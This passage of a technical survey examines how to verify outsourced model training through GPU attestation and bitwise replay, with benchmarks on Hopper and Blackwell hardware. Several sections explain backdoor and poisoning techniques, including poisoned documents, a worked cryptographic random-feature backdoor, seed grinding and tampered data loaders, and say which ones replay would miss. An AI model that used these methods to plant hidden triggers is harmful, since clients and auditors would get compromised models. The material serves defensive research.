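The measurement covers what the processor loaded at the start of a training run, not the weights the run produces weeks later. *ExclaveFL* (2024) points out that an auditor with only this kind of attestation would have to rerun the job to find out whether it produced the model in question.

The training program can close the gap by hashing its own inputs and outputs. *Laminator* (2024) defines a "proof of training" in which the hardware signs the hashes of the finished model, its architecture and the training data. *Fortify Your Foundations* (2024), which is mainly about running finished models, suggests a similar way to bind a model to its dataset. For the education start-up that wants to fine-tune a language model, the whole procedure could look like this:

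1. The start-up and the trainer agree on a specification and a software image, which contains the operating system, the GPU driver and the training code. The start-up builds the image itself and calculates the measurement it should have.
2. The trainer starts the image in a protected virtual machine. The start-up sends a nonce and checks the reports from the processor and the GPUs. It also checks that the GPUs aren't in Nvidia's developer mode, which exposes performance data and should fail attestation.
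3. The program loads the data and initial weights, and compares their hashes with the specification.
4. The program trains the model.
5. The program hashes the final weights and calculates v = H(nonce, specification, data root, initial weights, final weights), where each item after the nonce is itself a hash. The processor includes v in a second signed report.
6. The start-up hashes the weights it received, calculates v for itself, and checks that the signed report contains the same value.

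TDX reports have 64 bytes for data the program supplies, and v takes up 32 of them. If the trainer edits the weights after the run, their hash no longer matches v. If the trainer swaps documents, the program finds the wrong data root, and if the trainer changes the program to ignore this, the measurement changes.

The signature has to come from the hardware running the measured program, because if the trainer signed v with an ordinary key, the start-up would learn only who sent it. Alkharsh, Abadi and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined 29 systems in which small devices hand training to a stronger computer. They also showed in an experiment that authenticating messages can expose tampering in transit without confirming that the sender did the prescribed computation.

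Long training runs rarely finish without a restart. Gensyn, for example, completed Open-1B in seven parts. Attesting such a run would require a signed report for each part, and each part would have to start from the state whose hash is in the previous report. Otherwise, the trainer could alter a checkpoint on disk between parts.

### What Hopper and Blackwell protect

Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, was Nvidia's first with this protection. Blackwell, which includes the B200, is its successor.

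| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one protected virtual machine | one or eight | up to eight |
| NVLink traffic between GPUs | not encrypted with eight GPUs | encrypted |
| GPU memory | not encrypted | encrypted |
| Direct GPU networking between machines | unavailable | unavailable |

The entries on memory come from *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, attestation also covers the four switches that connect the GPUs, according to Nvidia's announcement. But the gradients travel between the GPUs unencrypted, so a client has to rely on the machine's physical security.

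Blackwell's eight-GPU mode took longer to become available than the white paper suggests. Nertney and Mandakolathur described it in August 2025, but that month's release notes from Nvidia (2025) still limited each protected virtual machine to one GPU. A user on Nvidia's developer forum later confirmed, in the thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that eight B200s were working with a newer driver. Nvidia now lists the B200 and B300 as supporting up to eight. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the encryption to a rack of 72 GPUs.

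Larger runs need several protected machines, each with its own attestation. The machines would have to check one another's reports before exchanging gradients. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording how a model was made, leaves this kind of coordination to future work.

### What the protection costs

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models on eight B200s in one machine, first with confidential computing on and then with it off. They changed nothing else.

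| Model | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, protected | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, BF16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, FP8 | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. Asad and Grunseid attribute the overhead in all three cases entirely to encrypting traffic between GPUs. The matrix multiplications ran at full speed. They measured only performance, assumed the system was secure, and left out the time needed for attestation and starting the virtual machine.

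An earlier study found much larger slowdowns. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, measured steps that took 8.68 times as long on average with four GPUs, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. The GPUs in these tests pass gradients around a ring. With n GPUs, each one performs 4(n − 1) encryptions or decryptions every time they add up a set of gradients. GPT-2-XL does this 142 times per training step, so with four GPUs the total is

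4 × (4 − 1) × 142 = 1,704

Sending the gradients in fewer, larger batches reduced GPT-2-XL's slowdown to about threefold.

These figures are probably a poor guide to Blackwell. Nvidia hadn't released drivers for encrypted multi-GPU training, so Lee and colleagues imitated the encryption in software. They checked their imitation against a real H100, but with a single GPU they couldn't check the traffic between GPUs. Blackwell has dedicated circuits for encrypting NVLink traffic. GPT-2-XL was also an unfavourable case because each GPU processed only one example per step, so the overhead was spread over little computation.

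There is less evidence about training on a single GPU. *PipeLLM* (2024) reports that fine-tuning throughput fell by 14.0% for a model with 13 billion weights and by 36.2% for one with 30 billion, because parts of the model had to move back and forth between CPU and GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second over the encrypted connection between the two, so moving 30 billion 16-bit weights once would take about six seconds. A model that fits in GPU memory avoids most of these transfers, but saving checkpoints still uses the slow connection. Copying the 96-gigabyte training state of an 8-billion-weight model from one GPU would take about ten seconds.

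No one appears to have published measurements for protected training across several machines. GPUs normally send data straight to the network card, but Nvidia's protected modes don't allow this, so the data have to go through the CPUs at both ends, over the same slow encrypted connections. Asad and Grunseid expect a newer standard for protected devices to remove this detour once GPUs, network cards and drivers all support it.

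### No second result to compare

Attestation doesn't require bitwise reproducibility because nobody compares two results. The trainer can use the fastest kernels, including ones that add numbers in a different order each time. An auditor doesn't need the same GPU model, a rounding log or a tolerance for numerical differences. On eight B200s, an attested BF16 run would take about 1.13 times as much GPU time as an ordinary run, compared with at least twice as much for two full runs.

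The signature shows which program ran, but not that the chip calculated correctly. If a GPU silently gets a multiplication wrong, the program continues and the processor signs a report on the incorrect weights. With attestation, the client won't accuse an honest trainer over such a fault, as it might after a failed replay, but it won't detect the fault either.

Allen and colleagues distinguish between trusting that a program ran and trusting that it does what its user intended. A signed report establishes only the first. For example, if the agreed training script downloads a software library when it starts, the measurement covers the script but not the library, so whoever controls the download can change the training without changing the measurement. If the script accepts commands over the network during the run, whoever sends them can do the same. A client who approves a measurement without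 examining the measured program therefore learns very little. Attestation also does not detect mistakes in the specification itself.

Trusted hardware also cannot show that a program's input data are correct. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches a weather report. The hardware can show which website the report came from, but not whether the forecast was right. In training, it can show that the program used a dataset with a certain hash, but the client still has to know what is in that dataset.

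### Trusting the chip maker and whoever holds the machine

Attestation lets the client use a single trainer, whereas refereed delegation needs two or more, at least one of them honest. But the client has to trust the companies that made the processor and the GPUs to have designed them without serious flaws and to keep their signing keys safe. Anyone who obtained a genuine attestation key could sign a report for a program that never ran, and the client could not tell. *ExclaveFL* notes that Intel's older SGX technology holds its attestation key in an enclave's memory, where it is vulnerable to leaks.

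Physical control of the machine is a bigger problem for a client who distrusts the trainer. These products were developed largely for cloud customers, who worry about intruders and curious administrators. A dishonest trainer may own the machine and have months alone with it. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Nvidia's design covers "basic physical attacks", such as a device that listens in on the connection between processor and GPU, but they list "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. Since 2025, researchers have published several physical attacks on the trusted execution environments in Intel and AMD servers, and both companies have responded that the technology is not meant to prevent such attacks.

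The client can reduce this risk by requiring the trainer to rent machines from a large cloud provider. The trainer then never touches the hardware, so a physical attack would need the provider's help. This is probably enough for a fine-tuning job where the provider has little to gain from helping. It doesn't help much if the provider is also the trainer, as with the commercial fine-tuning services that many clients use.

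Nvidia also excludes attacks that only stop the job, since the owner of a machine can always switch it off. Such an attack would leave the client without a model rather than with a wrong one.

### Combining enclaves with replay

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), a system for running language models, uses enclaves to keep data private during a replay. An operator runs the model on an ordinary GPU and publishes the encrypted request and answer with a signed receipt. The request fixes the software, GPU type, driver and random seed. Anyone can challenge the answer before a deadline.

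A challenge goes to a committee, whose members have put down deposits. Each member starts an enclave with the approved software. The decryption key is split among several servers, which release their shares only to enclaves that pass attestation. The enclave decrypts the request, runs the model again and compares the new answer with the original byte for byte. If at least two-thirds of the committee report a match, the original answer stands. Otherwise, the operator loses its deposit.

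The replay works because all parties use the same type of GPU. Every hash matched in 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, but none matched between an A100 and an H100. The deterministic kernels made the model about 1.8% slower. During testing, the team traced some mismatches to faulty memory, and it now requires operators to turn on error correction.

Alves and colleagues write that one honest verifier is enough to detect fraud, but winning the vote requires honest verifiers to hold two-thirds of the deposits. Under their rule, slightly more than a third of a committee could vote falsely and cost an honest operator its deposit. The privacy protection also has a gap. The operator has to run the model on the unencrypted request and isn't required to do so in an enclave, yet the paper lists the operator as never seeing that request.

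EigenAI doesn't cover training. The closest system that does is by Ge and colleagues, in which an enclave on the processor recomputes a random sample of the GPUs' work. It is meant for GPUs with no protection of their own, such as the A100. The enclave could in principle do all the training itself, but would take 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as ordinary GPU training on the language tasks and about 20 times as long on an image task. Recomputing only a sample keeps the overhead on the language tasks below 15%, but shows only that the trainer followed the rules of differential privacy.

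No published system appears to combine attested training with bit-for-bit replay, but one could reuse existing parts. The trainer would run deterministic kernels in a protected virtual machine and record a hash of each checkpoint. If researchers later broke that generation of chips, the client could still have the run replayed. An auditor could do the replay in its own enclave, which would give a trainer with secret weights or a client with private data less reason to refuse. In a dispute like Verde's, the referee's enclave would need to repeat only one operator, which a single protected GPU can already do.

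## What a matching replay does and does not rule out

Suppose an auditor repeats a whole training run and gets the same final hash as the trainer. Let S be the complete specification and Train the procedure it describes. The match then establishes that

delivered weights = Train(S)

down to the last bit, provided that the auditor is honest and the replay covers every step.

The match doesn't show that S is a good specification. Donaghy and colleagues concede that auditing Open-1B doesn't remove its biases, but they write that it lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". That claim is too strong, because an auditor who is certain which 400 billion tokens of text the model was trained on still can't tell from them what it learned.

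### Poison inside and outside the declared data

Two runs could both train on the same 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. In the first run, the trainer secretly adds the documents to the batches. In the second, the trainer is honest, but the client chose a public dataset that already contains the documents, because an outsider posted them on public websites a year earlier and a web crawler collected them.

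| | Trainer adds the documents secretly | Documents are in the declared dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Batches in the specification | clean | some poisoned |
| Batches the trainer uses | some poisoned | some poisoned |
| Batches the auditor uses | clean | some poisoned |
| Hashes | differ from the first poisoned step | match throughout |
| Delivered model | backdoored | backdoored |
| Auditor's model | clean | backdoored |

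The replay exposes the first attack and gives the client a clean model. In the second case, any auditor would only reproduce the backdoored model. The second run would also pass verification by cryptographic proof or hardware attestation, because the trainer followed the specification exactly.

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes attackers who can change only the dataset from attackers who also control the training process. In the defence it proposes, several cloud providers repeat parts of a run, and the client looks for a provider whose updates differ too much from the others'. In a test where half the providers each planted a different backdoor, the defence identified 99.6% of the malicious providers. But if the poison is in the client's dataset, every provider's model learns the same backdoor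 and no update stands out.

Other parts of the specification can carry a backdoor. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues mention backdoors in a model's architecture and in the software and hardware that run it, but their method doesn't cover them. Replay reproduces these backdoors if both parties use the same architecture, software and hardware.

### A backdoor made of random numbers

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model to approve or reject loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants a way to get any loan approved by making a tiny change to their forms, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

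One method from Goldwasser and colleagues backdoors a finished model by adding a part that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the company can produce, and if so overrides the model's decision. A replay of the model's training would expose the addition because it isn't in the specification. But if someone else then fine-tunes the backdoored model, the addition is part of the declared starting weights and architecture, so a replay of the fine-tuning would not expose it. For example, a replay of the fine-tuning ordered by the education start-up begins with Llama-70b and would not detect a backdoor already in it. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that most natural versions of this backdoor survive further training, so fine-tuning may not remove it.

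Their other method is a more direct problem for replay. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The model is a small network that computes features of an input x,

fᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

and decides according to the sign of w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₘfₘ(x). Training adjusts only the weights w. Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers that the trainer draws at the start and never changes.

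A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector k. It then draws each gᵢ so that it looks like ordinary random numbers, but gᵢ·k is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input shifts every cosine by half a turn:

fᵢ(x + k) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ) + 2π(gᵢ·k)) ≈ −fᵢ(x)

For example, if gᵢ·k is 2.5, a feature equal to cos(2π × 0.1), or 0.81, becomes cos(2π × 2.6), or −0.81. Every feature changes sign, so the sum does too, and a rejection becomes an approval.

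Goldwasser and colleagues prove that nobody without k can feasibly tell these numbers from honest ones, even with access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, as does much of post-quantum cryptography. An auditor who receives the gᵢ as part of the specification will get a perfect match. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a proof of correct training has the same gap, and they list three ways to close it: the client supplies the randomness, the trainer proves that it drew the numbers properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly.

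The construction is a proof of concept for networks with one hidden layer. Training a language model changes its initial weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive those changes. The backdoor also requires the trainer to be free to choose the individual numbers. If the specification derives them from a 32-byte seed with a standard generator, the trainer can only try seeds one by one, and would practically never find one that produces the hidden pattern.

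### Choosing the start and the order

A trainer that can declare any initial weights has a simpler way to cheat, which Choi and colleagues describe: it can train a model in secret, then declare the result to be the starting point of a harmless run. A replay of the declared run would still match. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to manage training data, suggests testing statistically whether the initial weights look random. That would catch trained weights that haven't been disguised, but Choi and colleagues report that such tests are loose enough for an attacker to get around.

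A trainer can also manipulate the model through the order of the data. If it knows the current weights, it can pick a batch of ordinary examples whose combined effect moves the weights in a direction it wants. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues note that reordering the data can, in the extreme, be enough to plant a backdoor. The replay still matches if the specification leaves the order open and the auditor copies it from the trainer's records.

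Deriving the order from a short seed removes most of this freedom, but the trainer can still try many seeds and keep the one it prefers. Suppose it wants four particular documents to fall in the last 1% of the run, where little later training will weaken their effect. A random order puts all four there with probability one in 100 million. The trainer would need to try about 100 million seeds on average, but it can check each one by computing the order, without training a model.

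### Fixing the data before drawing the seed

Choi and colleagues calculate the seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks so it can run experiments with different seeds. Changing one bit of the data produces unrelated initial weights and an unrelated data order. The trainer must therefore fix the data before it knows the weights, so it can't design a batch to suit particular weights. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) similarly takes the data order from the Merkle root of the committed data.

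The trainer can still search for a seed that puts the four documents where it wants them. The choice of r allows about 4.3 billion seeds, and around 43 of them would work. Even without r, a trainer that supplies the data could get a new seed by adding a space to one document.

It is safer to include a random value that nobody knows at the time of the commitment. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) requires a seed that no one can predict before it is generated, and compares this to Bitcoin, where each new puzzle depends on the last block. The parties to a training contract could also draw the seed together:

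1. They publish a hash of the specification, which is complete except for the seed.
2. The client, the trainer and the auditor each choose a secret random string and publish its hash.
3. After all three hashes are out, they reveal the strings.
4. They hash the strings together with the hash from step 1, and the result is the seed.

One honest participant is enough to make the seed unpredictable. But the last party to reveal its string can work out the seed first and refuse to reveal the string if it doesn't like the result. The contract should treat a refusal as a breach instead of allowing a new draw. Alternatively, the parties could agree to use the hash of a future block on a public blockchain. In either case, the trainer must get only one draw per job, or it could keep abandoning runs until it gets a seed that suits it.

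Choi and colleagues' method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated during training. If the model's answers are bitwise reproducible, the parties could fix the prompts and the rule for drawing random numbers in advance, which would determine the rest of the data. But a fairly chosen random seed doesn't protect against poisoned documents in the declared data. Souly and colleagues placed their poisoned documents at random among the training data, and the backdoor still worked.

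### Software that both sides share

Matching hashes can't reveal an error that both parties make. Open-1B's auditors all rely on Gensyn's proprietary RepOps library, and most other trainers and auditors share closed Nvidia libraries such as cuBLAS and cuDNN. cuBLAS has a bug that produces wrong totals for very long sums, and two parties using it would get the same wrong totals. Yang and colleagues noticed the bug only because they compared cuBLAS with kernels they had written themselves.

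A malicious library's data loader could hash every batch correctly but pass the network an altered batch whenever a document contains a certain phrase. The trainer and the auditor would both train on the altered text, and the recorded hashes would still match the agreed dataset.

A replay with independently written software would expose this. Such software is easiest to write when the correct result doesn't depend on any particular program. Exact sums, as in CertiSum, and correctly rounded functions, as in RepDL, each have one right answer, so a second team can work from the mathematical definition. For RepOps, the team would need details that the Open-1B paper leaves out. Independent software doesn't remove flaws in a chip design that both parties use, so they still have to trust the chip maker, as they do with attestation.

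### Changes after the audit

A replay covers only weights with one particular hash. The start-up can check the file it receives against that hash, but if the trainer also hosts the model, the start-up sees only the model's answers. Xia and colleagues warn that a provider may serve a smaller or more heavily quantized model than the one it advertises. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, changes the hash even when the provider is honest. The specification therefore needs to include the conversion, so that an auditor can repeat it.

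Comparing the main weight file may not be enough, because a host could leave those weights unchanged and load a small adapter alongside them, or add hidden instructions to every prompt.

A client can check a hosted model's answers by having someone rerun the model or by asking for a cryptographic proof. Xia and colleagues report that proving one 2,048-token pass through a model with 13 billion weights takes close to 15 minutes. They also list a company's much faster figure of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-weight version of Gemma 4 on one H100.

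### Auditing secret models and data

An auditor who repeats a run needs the weights, the data and the code, which many companies won't hand over. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that this limits who can audit closed models, such as those OpenAI fine-tunes for customers. The companies best equipped to repeat a large run are often the trainer's competitors.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests auditors with a legal duty of secrecy. This may be enough for an ordinary fine-tuning job, but a court can't undo a leak of valuable weights. Shavit's proposed "trusted cluster" gives stronger protection. It is isolated and has no permanent storage, and the inspector learns only agreed facts, such as the model's score on a test or the general make-up of its data. However, the cluster must be powerful enough to repeat the training. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*,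 published on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also plans to check records in isolated facilities, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback if they mature. It checks only a random sample to keep costs low.

Zero-knowledge proofs hide the data and the weights. However, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that they don't hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because the checker has to know what is being proved.

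In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) try to keep the procedure private too. Software on the trainer's machine records a fingerprint of the weights at every step and replays a random 1% of the steps. Outsiders check the resulting certificate without repeating the training. For a 2-billion-weight model on two H100s, this slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. The practical version depends on the trainer being unable to forge or alter an obfuscated program, even though the trainer controls the machine it runs on. If a trainer tampered with only one step, the change would probably go undetected because only 1% of steps are replayed.

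### From a hidden act to a declared one

Even with these gaps, replay makes an attacker's job harder. A trainer can otherwise plant a backdoor and leave no record, but when a replay matches, the cause of any backdoor must be in the specification or in the shared software and hardware, where other people can look for it.

Replay also makes existing defences more useful. Some methods look for poisoned examples as outliers in the network's internal representations of its training data. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues explain that a client can't rely on these methods if the trainer may have used different data from what it claims. A matching replay confirms which data the trainer used. It also rules out tricks such as secretly lowering the learning rate on poisoned examples, which was enough to defeat a common backdoor detector in their tests. But some attacks, such as Adaptive Blend, evade the outlier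 methods by changing only the dataset.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for optimism about backdoors in declared data. If an attacker plants a backdoor using m examples, labelled by whether they contain the trigger, the training procedure has learned to recognise the trigger from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can therefore run the same procedure and learn to recognise it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, triggers that were too hard for the defender to learn were also too hard for the attacker to plant.

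The result doesn't cover backdoors planted through the weights or the training randomness, but replay with a fairly drawn seed rules those out. It also doesn't cover training examples that the attacker has optimised for a secret trigger. And the defender needs representative examples of the trigger, which may be available only after the backdoor has caused harm.

Once someone discovers the trigger, a declared dataset is valuable evidence. Anyone with the data can search it for the trigger, find out where the poisoned documents came from, and retrain from the last checkpoint before the first of those documents was used. This may deter a trainer or data supplier with a reputation to lose, but it would hardly deter an anonymous person who posts web pages.

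Finding the poisoned documents beforehand is much harder. If a dataset has 400 million documents and 250 are poisoned, someone who reads 10,000 at random has about a 0.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one. A program can scan every document and would probably flag gibberish, but it could miss poisoned text that reads normally.

A zero-knowledge proof that hides the training data takes away part of this benefit, because the client knows that the trainer used the committed documents but can't search them. Liu and Sharma's certificate keeps some of the benefit by letting anyone who already suspects a particular text check whether the trainer used it.
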